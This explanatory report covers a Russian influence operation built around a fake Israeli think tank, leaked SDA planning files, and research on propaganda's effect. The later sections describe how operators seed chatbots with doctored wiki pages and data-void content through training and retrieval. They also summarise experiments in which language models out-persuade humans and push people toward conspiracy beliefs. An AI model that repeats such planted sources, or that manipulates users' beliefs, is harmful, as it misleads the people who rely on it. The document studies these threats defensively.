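SDA is a public relations firm that works for Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, Gambashidze's partner, Nikolay Tupikin, runs a second company, GK Struktura, that is in practice part of the same business. In 2024 the US Department of Justice released an affidavit in which an FBI agent testified that SDA was under the Presidential Administration's "direction and control". The UK added sanctions on 49 of the firm's writers, translators and video makers in May 2026.

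Journalists obtained a first large set of SDA files in 2024. A second set, of several dozen files, became public in 2026, and Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, gave the fullest account of it. It covers operations from 2025 and plans for 2026, and includes screenshots from a workplace chat service that SDA staff shared with government officials. (VSquare dates this leak to May 2025, presumably a slip for 2026, since one of the leaked screenshots shows a website registered in March 2026.)

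The central figure in the chats is Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration whom the EU sanctioned in 2024 for working with SDA. She dealt with funding but did not always make the final decision. In one chat, she is waiting for approval from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

Calling all of these "SDA's documents" is slightly misleading because many files have no clear author, as Laine and colleagues warn. A given plan may have come from SDA, the administration or somebody else. gnidaproject thinks the chat service probably connected all the contractors who make propaganda for foreign audiences under the administration's control.

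A user called "Immanuel Kant" sent the think tank plan to Zakharova. She asked this user to print documents, so gnidaproject believes "Kant" was probably one of her assistants. An assistant could have been forwarding a plan that someone else wrote. Šlerka, who has the whole document, attributes it to SDA employees.

### The plan for an institute in Israel

The document is titled "Project for an NGO / Institute / Think Tank in Israel" and was created on 28 December 2024, according to its metadata. Šlerka writes that it addresses the problem that Western media, opinion leaders and prominent social media users see no legitimate source behind Russian narratives. The planners considered a new research centre in Israel the best solution.

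The planners wanted the institute's founders to be Israeli citizens with a degree in political science. The institute would send its research to the main Western media and present its material officially, so that publications "of any level" could refer to it. The document also contains a marketing strategy for spreading the results.

This diagnosis makes sense from the planners' point of view. A fake copy of Le Monde's website benefits from the newspaper's credibility only until someone checks the address, and no careful editor can cite it. Writers can cite an institute with a name and a legal registration in a footnote. Like many real think tanks, it can also be wrong or biased without being an obvious forgery.

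The planners therefore wanted others to pick up their material. By their standard, a year without a mention in the leading Western press would be a major failure, while having only 200 Instagram followers would matter much less. None of the citations of IBI described earlier is in a major Western outlet, so they fall well short of what the planners wanted.

### How closely IBI fits the plan

Le Monde pointed out the resemblance between IBI and the plan on the day OpenAI published its report. The table compares them.

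| | The plan | IBI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Israel | Nonprofit registered in Israel, address in Tel Aviv |
| Founders | Israeli citizens with a degree in political science | An Israeli citizen born in Odesa; the website named no founder |
| Products | Research for Western media to cite | A country index, country reports and mostly copied articles |
| Route to readers | Mailings to the main Western media, official presentations, marketing | Social media posts, advertising, invented personas, articles by people with ties to IBI |
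| Date | File created 28 December 2024 | Domain registered 22 February 2025, content from late summer |

IBI matches the leaked plan least closely in its choice of founders. The planners evidently wanted people whose nationality and education would make the institute look respectable, yet IBI left its founder off its website, where a political scientist's name would have been useful. Perhaps the operators could not find a suitable person and used borrowed experts instead, or IBI's creators may have been following a different plan.

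The dates are closer, although VSquare overstates how close by writing that IBI's website "appeared online" in February 2025. Only the domain appeared then, 56 days after the file was created, and it still had no content in July. Somebody may have reserved the name while waiting for money or for the Israeli registration, but a five-month pause would be equally normal for a project unconnected to Zakharova.

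Fake research centres are common in Russian operations. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for example, is a Moscow "think tank" that worked under a Russian military intelligence officer, according to press reporting that gnidaproject cites. Fake research centres in Israel are much rarer, which makes it less likely that the plan and IBI match by coincidence. An outsider could not have copied the plan, because it was secret until 2026, by which time IBI was already active. A rival contractor working for the same officials could have copied it, which would still link IBI to the Presidential Administration, though not to SDA.

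### Who was behind IBI

OpenAI and Meta both pointed to Russia, but neither company named an organisation. Attribution to SDA therefore depends on investigations by journalists, who reached different conclusions.

Šlerka is the most cautious. The investigation for investigace.cz found no evidence that SDA operates IBI and no overlap in their technical infrastructure, such as shared servers or registration details, which often reveal that two websites have the same owner. One of the usual kinds of proof is therefore missing, but this doesn't clear SDA, because a firm that had thousands of its documents leaked in 2024 had good reason to keep a new project separate.

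Šlerka showed only that SDA had a similar idea, but VSquare writes that investigace.cz "tied the project to" SDA. The summary above the Czech article partly explains the discrepancy, since it says that SDA had "the same plan" in 2024. The English version says only that the firm "had planned influence operations" by then.

VSquare, Delfi Estonia and Shomrim report that accounts promoted IBI with interviews also used on Doppelgänger's fake news sites. SDA and Zakharova's team oversee Doppelgänger, so the journalists see the shared interviews as another link between IBI and the Russian administration.

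This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone can download a published interview and repost it, and IBI's operators routinely copied other people's work. The interviews may not have come from SDA either. In *Revealed*, Cristo (2026) describes a catalogue of several hundred interviews that a hack of the propaganda site RRN exposed, and attributes the coordination of such sites to ANO Dialog, a nonprofit set up by the Russian government. An interview that IBI's accounts posted before it appeared anywhere else would be much better evidence of a common source.

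The evidence about people is harder to dismiss. IBI's founders have close ties to the suspect in the Estonian spying case, whom ipress.ua identifies as Alexei Martynov. VSquare reports that he has acted as a front for the Russian administration. If so, IBI's founders are one person removed from the officials who received the plan. However, close ties could mean anything from friendship to employment.

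The Insider relies on SDA's internal papers and on links between IBI's leaders and other groups with a pro-Russian message. The papers show that SDA's consultants planned organisations abroad that would pass as independent research centres. The Insider's summary of its investigation cites no document in which SDA names IBI.

There is strong evidence that people in Russia promoted IBI. Somebody close to the Presidential Administration was probably involved, though this is not proven. An official there received a plan for much the same institute, and IBI's founders knew someone who had reportedly worked for the administration. There is little evidence that SDA itself ran IBI day to day. A payment record, a message approving the plan or a later chat mentioning "Burke" could quickly change this assessment. For now, the public evidence supports no claim much stronger than Brandt's from September,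 that IBI "appears to sit at the center" of a Russian influence operation.

### A proposed budget

The $80,000 budget that news reports attribute to IBI is a proposal in the plan. "Immanuel Kant" sent it to Zakharova with the document shortly before 19 January 2025. No published record shows that anyone approved the money, paid it or spent it on IBI.

The figure also leaves out most of the proposed cost, because the 3 million roubles a month would come on top of it. VSquare converts the monthly sum to $36,000. If it was to run for the same six months as the $80,000, the total would be:

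- $80,000 + 6 × $36,000 = $296,000

At the January 2025 exchange rate of roughly 100 roubles to the dollar, the monthly sum was closer to $30,000 and the total about $260,000. Either way, the recurring costs are more than twice the headline figure.

Some proposals in the same leak seem never to have been carried out. Laine and colleagues found a plan to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris in the name of Ukrainian nationalists, and another to float 30 sex dolls down the Seine with an anti-migrant slogan. Nobody reported either one happening. A budget line in such a leak is evidence of what the planners wanted and what they thought it would cost.

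The proposal still indicates the planners' priorities. IBI's operators spent $6,400 on Meta ads, about 2% of the larger total. If the proposal did pay for IBI, most of the money went to things other than those ads, and the inclusion of opinion leaders would fit the journalist's retracted admission of taking cash.

### Success measured in texts

A file called "Projects 2026" shows what the Russian contractor SDA promised to deliver from a fake think tank. An English translation, *Projects 2026*, is on the blog of the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, with a warning that the figures are SDA's own targets and claims. The first of the file's eight projects is a think tank with an English website already online and German, French and Spanish versions to follow.

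One leaked screenshot shows a site called the World Center for Strategic Studies, which publishes analyses without authors' names and whose domain dates from 30 March 2026, according to Laine and colleagues. The site is probably not IBI, because IBI had been publishing for months by then and the entry mentions neither Israel nor an index. The entry is useful here only as an example of how such a project defines success.

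| Monthly target | Each site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked or summarised reports from respected think tanks | 50 | 200 |
| Original publications | 6 | 24 |
| Original reports | 2 | 8 |
| All texts | 58 | 232 |

The file gives a rounded total of 230 texts, plus 500 images and 300 social media posts. About 86% of the texts were to be reworked from other people's research, chosen because the topics suited Russia. The SDA site's planned method resembles IBI's, except that IBI copied whole articles instead of rewriting them.

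The entry sets no target for visitors, citations or readers, so a team that published all 232 texts could report that it had met its goals in full even if nobody read them.

Other entries make the output look larger by counting versions and translations separately, or by including copied posts. A project aimed at France, "AI News", was to produce 90 video clips a month in versions for six platforms, which the file records as 540 videos. In the project "Russian Wave", 200 long articles count as 400 after staff translate them into French and German. For a third project, employees were to copy 30 to 40 posts a day by French opposition figures onto a website, for a total of about 1,000 "publications" a month.

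Output targets are not foolish in themselves. A client in the Kremlin can check whether a contractor delivered 230 texts, whereas nobody can easily check whether those texts changed a German voter's mind. Real publishers set quotas too. One of the eight projects also promises monthly analyses of how narratives spread among opinion leaders, so the planners had some interest in what happened after publication. (The file includes targets for influencing AI systems as well, which belong with the evidence on chatbots.)

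SDA has occasionally set goals that look more like results. In 2023 its team working on Israel had two months to get mainstream Israeli media discussing a postwar settlement for Ukraine and possible successors to President Zelensky, according to Lyndell and Aronov. But journalists discuss such topics without Russian prompting, so the team could have collected existing articles and taken credit for them.

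### Coverage as proof of impact

A contractor whose own posts perform poorly can still show the client news coverage. In September 2025, a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The internal report on the operation included a boast about "wide coverage in world media outlets" and ended with a long list of news articles in three languages. After vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of German cars and tried to make the Greens look responsible, a user called "Edward Bernays" told Zakharova in another chat that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle "is writing about us".

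The leak also contains reports on two invented stories about politicians' property. One report claims more than ten million views for a story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille, and the other claims more than 86 million for a story that a Dubai apartment had been bought for Zelensky's mother. gnidaproject attributes both reports to Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation known for fabricated news stories, so they are not examples of how SDA reported its own work. But they went to the same official, and they emphasize articles debunking the stories and how many people those articles reached.

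A contractor has an incentive to count views of fact-checks as part of its own reach. If a false story got 100,000 views and a fact-check of it got two million, the contractor could report 2.1 million views for the topic, even though most of them were of the fact-check. The leaked reports may not have added the numbers this way, but a client who saw the reach of debunks listed as results could easily count it towards the operation's success.

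One goal in the leaked chats is to strengthen Russia's image as a global power. According to one message, the more Russia takes part in influence campaigns around the world, the stronger that image becomes. For this goal, exposure is itself a success. An article that refuted every claim in a campaign would still serve it quite well if it described the Russian operation as vast and skilful.

The most systematic support for this argument comes from *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study from Lund University in Sweden. Pamment and Tsurtsumia examined more than 3,000 leaked documents and concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the impact of SDA's Doppelgänger campaign. They also found that countermeasures had not worked as intended, because SDA had exploited them to strengthen its position in Russia's information war.

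There is no evidence so far that IBI's operators used the August reports in this way. The leak became public three months before OpenAI and Meta published them, so it could not contain the operators' reaction. Still, the operators could quote OpenAI's remark about "such elaborate lengths" to support a request for next year's budget.

### Evidence of real capacity

The contractors do more than produce paperwork, so there is reason to take SDA's operations seriously even if one doubts its claims about public opinion. The pigs' heads were real, and a court in Serbia convicted three men over them. Pamment, who co-wrote the sceptical assessment of Doppelgänger, told Laine and colleagues that the newer documents showed "a pattern of reckless escalation".

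Officials and contractors could also find willing speakers. Cristo reports that the hacked RRN catalogue led to more than 500 interviewees from over 50 countries, including legislators and former high-ranking officers from NATO states. Some knew more than others about who was interviewing them. Most of those reporters contacted did not answer questions or could not remember who had arranged the interview. Persuading that many people to appear takes staff, contacts and time, even if few viewers watched the results.

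A case from January 2025, the month of the think tank proposal, shows that the operation had some capacity but exaggerated it. Zakharova wrote that "major Israeli media outlets" had tentatively agreed to publish experts put forward by Paul Vallely, a retired American general, and put the chance of success at 90%. In March the Russian state news agency TASS quoted an interview with Vallely on Galey Israel. This partly matched her claim, but Galey Israel is a regional radio station. Vallely told reporters that he did not recall the interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entity. The documents do not show whether he knew of a Russian role.

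In October 2026, Doppelgänger used more than a thousand fake accounts to spread about 150,000 posts in three days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026), which reports the findings of a company that tracks disinformation. That is about 50 posts per account per day, which means the operators still had a working system of accounts and software four years after the campaign began. But like the numbers SDA promises its clients, the 150,000 figure measures output, and the posts could have had many readers or almost none.

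Capacity and support from the top don't guarantee that an operation will have an effect. gnidaproject describes an SDA plan to keep Viktor Orbán in power in Hungary, which failed even though Putin had reportedly endorsed it. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that advises EU and NATO governments, told Laine and colleagues that the effects of SDA's work might take years to become visible. That may be true, but a contractor could also say this to excuse poor results, so the claim needs evidence.

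### How to write about an exposed operation

Before August 2026, an editor who looked up IBI could find a polished website and a long list of professors, but no warning that it was fake. Companies and journalists have to publish reports on the operation so that editors can find such a warning, but they still need to decide what to include.

Figures from the operators themselves need to be identified as such wherever they appear. For example, SDA planned to publish 230 texts a month, and writing that it publishes that many would present a target as an achievement.

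Investigators should give low audience figures as numbers near the top of a report. OpenAI mentions the "relatively small audiences" in its opening paragraphs, but the same sentence describes the campaign's elaborate construction, so a contractor could quote only the flattering half. Meta's figures are much harder to use as advertising because no client would be impressed by such a small following. When investigators know only the number of posts, they should say that they don't know how many people read them.

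Some details also damage an influence operation more than others. An operator can present a headline about a sophisticated Kremlin network as praise, but gains little from a report that identifies articles for editors to correct or an account for banks to examine, or shows that UNICEF and a vice-rector in Brno do not want to be associated with the institute. The most useful exposures of IBI included many such details.

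## Experiments and exposure studies on propaganda's effect

No published study has measured whether IBI changed anyone's views, and neither Šlerka nor Brandt attempted to. This is normal for influence operations. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment (Courchesne, Shapiro and Thange, 2021), called research on how such operations affect beliefs, votes and violence "limited and scattered".

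Any estimate of IBI's effect therefore has to rely on studies of other cases. In experiments, people who read a propaganda article often come to agree with it, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Outside experiments, most people never read such articles, and researchers have struggled to detect any effect. On plausible assumptions, one widely read newspaper article that cited the index could have changed more minds than IBI's own posts did.

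### Propaganda articles written by a language model

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested six short articles that journalists and researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They also had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate.

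The 8,221 participants were US adults. Each read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For comparison, they also gave their opinion on the other four claims without reading articles about them.

| What people read about the topic | Share who agreed with the claim | Increase in percentage points |
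|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | – |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| Better prompt, most convincing article on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 |

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists, and a little editing closed the gap. The last row is probably too favourable to the model, because the researchers picked the best articles using the same survey answers they then reported. Some of those articles would have scored highest by luck.

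These are large effects, but the claims were obscure, and few participants probably had firm opinions about them. IBI's report on France, by contrast, attacks Emmanuel Macron, and most French readers made up their minds about him years ago. The researchers also measured agreement right after participants read the articles and then told them that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the study cannot show how long the change would have lasted.

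GPT-3 is now outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several later studies found that AI matches human experts at writing persuasive text.

### Conversations with newer models

Most recent experiments test chatbots that argue with people. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them.

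Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, a difference of about three to three and a half points. These figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about seven points. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims, but these do not seem to have caused the added persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more convincing. IBI's choice of genuine scholarly articles and a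 table of numbers therefore seems sensible, although the study did not test whether the source of the facts mattered.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. It also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers.

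The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words, against 294 for the unrestricted AI. With replies of about 51 words, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A short post on X gives a model little room to use its main strength, and readers who question the post get an answer only if the operators reply.

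*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos in two survey experiments covering 19,145 people and seven models. Chatbots raised support by 20.3 points for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, so part of the difference may come from the length of exposure. The evidence on the second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, and the comparison had to use an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment.

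Two other papers from 2026 cover more than ordinary policy questions. Their main findings are in their titles: *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

As far as anyone knows, IBI's operators used AI for short posts and replies, not for conversations like those in the chatbot experiments. The experiments are evidence of what a future operation could achieve if it persuaded people to talk to its chatbot for ten minutes.

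### A Russian news site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a site in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. It helped spread a false story, repeated by members of the US Congress, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, its operators filled the site with articles copied almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

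The operators sometimes forgot to delete notes that the model had added to its articles. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used these notes in *Generative propaganda* to identify some of the model's instructions and date the change to 20 September 2023. They collected 22,889 articles from the months around that date.

After it began using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. Comparing with the two months just before the change would probably have overstated AI's effect, because output had dropped sharply by then. The researchers could not rule out that new staff or funding also contributed to the increase.

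The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about crime, guns and international news. The increases in crime and gun coverage remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Their main measure of variety, entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or 55%. However, they calculated it for each article and averaged the results, so it measures how many topics a typical article mixed. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

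To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read some of them. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles on one subject, the test could easily have missed a modest loss of quality.

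IBI's operators relied on copying, as DC Weekly's did before they adopted AI. Switching to AI rewriting might have let IBI publish more without making its site less convincing. But Wack and colleagues did not measure DC Weekly's readership, and publishing more achieves little if the audience stays small. If IBI's typical post got 50 views, publishing 2.4 times as many posts would add 70 views for every post the operators used to publish.

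### Whether a respectable source changes minds

IBI's operators presumably expected an essay to be more convincing if it came from an institute with professors and an index. Experiments only partly support that expectation.

The best evidence in their favour comes from an experiment with 701 government policy analysts in four Canadian provinces. Researchers showed all the analysts the same research summaries but changed the names of the organisations behind some of them. According to Public Health Post, the name alone strongly affected how credible the analysts found the research. They rated research as more credible when it was attributed to an academic source and less credible when it was attributed to a think tank. A minimum wage study by the Fraser Institute, a prominent right-wing think tank, was rated especially low when it carried the institute's name.

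If these results apply to IBI, the borrowed professors were more useful to it than the label "think tank". But the analysts rated credibility, not whether they had changed their minds about a policy. Goldstein and colleagues found that trust and agreement can differ, since only 38.7% of readers considered the original propaganda trustworthy, but 47.4% agreed with its claims.

Ordinary social media users may pay even less attention to the source. In *Popularity or partisanship* (2025), neither teenagers nor adults found tweets from news organisations more credible than other tweets, and the news organisations' tweets did not change their views on policy. Naming an institute may therefore do little to make a post more credible or persuasive to someone scrolling past it.

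The closest evidence on rankings is *Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair, 2024), an Israeli survey experiment in which participants learned how their country ranked on human rights or the environment. A high rank tended to improve their opinion of the country's performance, but they seemed to dismiss a low one. A German who reads that Germany scores badly on sovereignty might likewise reject the ranking. IBI tends to praise a country's sovereignty before warning of its loss, which avoids this problem. Nobody has tested whether readers who accept the praise also accept the warning.

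All these experiments measure how final readers react. IBI also had to convince editors and others who decide what people read. The Canadian analysts are the nearest equivalent, and they did react to names.

A fairly simple experiment could test IBI's method directly. People tend to trust sources they already agree with, so comparing real outlets cannot isolate the effect of credibility. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2023), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, varying how credible it looked, and randomly assigning people to read opinion pieces under its name. Researchers could do the same with an invented institute. One group would read a report on France with no source, a second would see the same report with the institute's name, and a third would also see an index and a list of professors.

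### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The most informative study outside the laboratory concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans during the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys in April and October 2016. After the election, the survey company YouGov asked them how they had voted.

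The researchers collected every post over eight months by the accounts participants followed and looked for posts from the Russian accounts. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one. But 1% of participants accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Self-described strong Republicans, who were the least likely to need persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

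In the last month of the campaign, even the average participant's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their minds more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in views on eight policy issues, perceived polarisation or voting. For the vote, they estimated a shift of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

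That interval includes a shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users, but only about 21% of adults used Twitter, so this is about 0.16 points across all adults. It would change the gap between the candidates by at most 0.33 points, which is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. This assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were typical and voted at the same rate as everyone else.

The study is less conclusive about policy views. For nearly all of those results, the researchers could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a unit used to compare effects measured on different scales. They cite a large field experiment in which television issue ads had an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, so the Twitter study could have missed an effect 20 times as large as that of the ads.

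The study acknowledges several limits. Its data showed which posts could have appeared in a feed, but not which ones people saw. Exposure could not be assigned at random, so a hidden difference between heavily exposed people and others might have masked an effect. The study covered neither Facebook nor the hacking of politicians' emails. It also suggests that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

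An earlier study of interactions with the same Russian accounts had a weaker design. Its data covered one month in late 2017, a year after the election and after Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

The Twitter campaign had a far larger potential audience than IBI's posts and no detectable effect, so a large effect from those posts is very unlikely. The comparison is less useful for citations in newspapers or academic work, which the study did not cover. The study also suggests caution in treating uptake as evidence of influence, because by election day 75% to 80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users, and the researchers still found no change in attitudes.

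### Why experiments overstate the effect in the field

In a typical experiment, researchers pay people to read a text and ask for their opinion a few minutes later. This method, called forced exposure, removes IBI's hardest step, getting people to look at its material.

In experiments for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot and a campaign video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points some weeks later. They then asked 12 experts how the video would do as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median expert expected 14% of the effect seen in the experiment, and estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

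The experts' guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, so two analysts could start from the same experiment and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 60. The guesses also concern ads that viewers have to sit through, and a social media post is much easier to ignore.

Chen and colleagues also bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to their chatbot. Even with a one-dollar payment, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warned in 2025 that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people best may be hard to bring about outside a survey.

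Repetition, however, could make propaganda more persuasive in real life than in these experiments. A Telegram subscriber may see the same message every week, whereas participants usually see it once. Repetition makes a claim seem more true, a well-established phenomenon that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls the "illusory truth effect". According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers have also generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure but build up over several. Repetition could matter for a channel's loyal audience, but much less for someone who sees one IBI post by accident.

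### A rough calculation

The size of an operation's effect depends on two numbers:

- effect = people exposed × change per person

The following inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. None of them is a measurement of IBI.

Suppose 5,000 people see an IBI post arguing that France has lost its independence. If it worked as well as a GPT-3 article did in the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, it would raise agreement by 19.1 points. Suppose also that the real-world effect is 14% of that, as the median expert guessed for YouTube ads, and that 40% of it remains after a month, roughly as in the British chatbot study:

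- 19.1 × 0.14 × 0.40 = 1.07 percentage points
- 5,000 × 1.07% = about 53 people

Now suppose that a newspaper article uses the index to make the same argument and 100,000 people open it. The index takes up only a few lines, so assume half the change per person:

- 100,000 × 0.535% = about 535 people

The table repeats both calculations with the lowest and highest guesses from the experts.

| Real-world effect as a share of the experimental effect | People changed by the post | People changed by the article |
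|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 38 |
| 14% | 53 | 535 |
| 60% | 229 | 2,292 |

The totals are very uncertain, but in every row the article changes ten times as many people as the post because it has 20 times the audience and half the effect per person. The article would still match the post if its effect per person were only a twentieth of the post's.

Better writing could not make up the difference. In the experiment, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims before reading anything, so an article that persuaded everyone else would add only 75.6 percentage points, about four times the assumed 19.1. The best-performing GPT-3 articles added 28.3 points, which would raise the post's total from 53 people to 79. Audience size has no comparable limit, and *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Popular content often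 reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

The estimate therefore depends more on uptake than on the views of IBI's own posts. A one-in-ten chance of getting such an article published would be worth about as much to the operators as the post.

Several things could weaken this conclusion. Nobody has publicly identified an independent article about the index with close to 100,000 readers. A citation also may not support the operators' message, as with the comparison of Portugal and Argentina. The Telegram channels' combined subscriptions exceed the article's assumed audience, although the channels seldom mentioned IBI.

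The formula also gives every reader equal weight. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* cites a claim from earlier research that US lawmakers routinely pass opinion pieces to colleagues during debates. Neither the formula nor a survey of the general public would capture what such readers do after reading a piece.

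## Whether chatbots repeat material from such sites

Chatbots could bring IBI's claims to people who have never visited its website or seen its posts. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, 42% of American adults now use AI chatbots to search for information. If one of them asks which countries are truly independent and the answer quotes the Burke Sovereignty Index, OpenAI's and Meta's counts of IBI's audience would not include that person. Several audits have found chatbots repeating material from Russian propaganda sites, most often on subjects that reliable sources barely cover. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether chatbots repeat IBI's material.

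### Training and retrieval

A website's text can get into a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval. In training, a developer adjusts a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. One page among billions usually has little effect on the model, so an operator has to get a claim onto many pages and then wait for the next model. Once a model has learned a claim, taking the website down does not remove it. IBI's site had almost no content before autumn 2025, so a model whose training text ends earlier cannot have learned anything from it.

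In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question, reads some of the results and bases its answer on them, usually with links. A new page can appear in answers as soon as the search engine has listed it. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's index, while ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google. Different chatbots can therefore find different sources for the same question.

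Retrieval is the more likely route for a site as small and new as IBI's. It is most open to manipulation in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that search engines and chatbots use poor sources. A page on IBI's site about whether France belongs to NATO would compete with thousands of better ones, but IBI may be almost the only source on how much "cognitive sovereignty" Slovakia has. The name "Burke Sovereignty Index" was also a data void. Before August 2026, the known pages about the index came from IBI, people connected to it, or writers who took the index at face value.

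### Russian plans for "training" AI platforms

SDA's leaked file "Projects 2026" shows that some Russian operators regard chatbots as an audience. Two of its eight projects are "self-populating knowledge bases", imitations of Wikipedia that staff edit to favour Russia. The database for Germany already held more than 200,000 pages and the one for Armenia more than 50,000. According to the translation on Khodorkovsky's blog, each month staff on each project were to edit 100 articles, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times, and carry out "training" of six AI platforms on those articles 500 times.

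The file does not define what counts as one act of training. The Bloomberg report *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the German target as training six platforms a month and leaves out the 500. SDA has no control over how OpenAI or Google trains its models. "Training" may mean something as simple as giving a chatbot a link to an edited article and asking questions about it. That would influence one conversation, but probably not anyone else's answers unless the developer later trained a model on the conversation.

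Baker and Bengani also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January 2026. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target of false Russian stories, decisively won an election. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack editors to keep them current. This is a good reason to doubt that many people would use such a site, but a chatbot might still retrieve a single doctored page on an obscure subject, even if the rest of the site is years out of date.

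Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, was more worried about smaller languages than about English. Developers may have too few people who know these languages to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

The intent behind these projects does not prove the same intent behind IBI, because the targets concern other websites and nobody has shown that SDA runs the institute. Even the think tank in the same file, which is probably not IBI, has targets for texts, images and social media posts but none for AI platforms. OpenAI did not describe chatbots as an audience for IBI either. The fake papers that Meta found on academic platforms might have ended up in training data, but the operators may only have wanted scholars to find them.

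### An institute that writes for chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the Israeli-funded site that purports to be an American think tank, is a much clearer case of an institute that writes for chatbots. The Guardian investigated it in August 2026, and *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) gives the newspaper's figures. Hanover published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words. On two of those days it released 73 reports with almost 354,000 words, more than a staff of ordinary size could research and write in two days.

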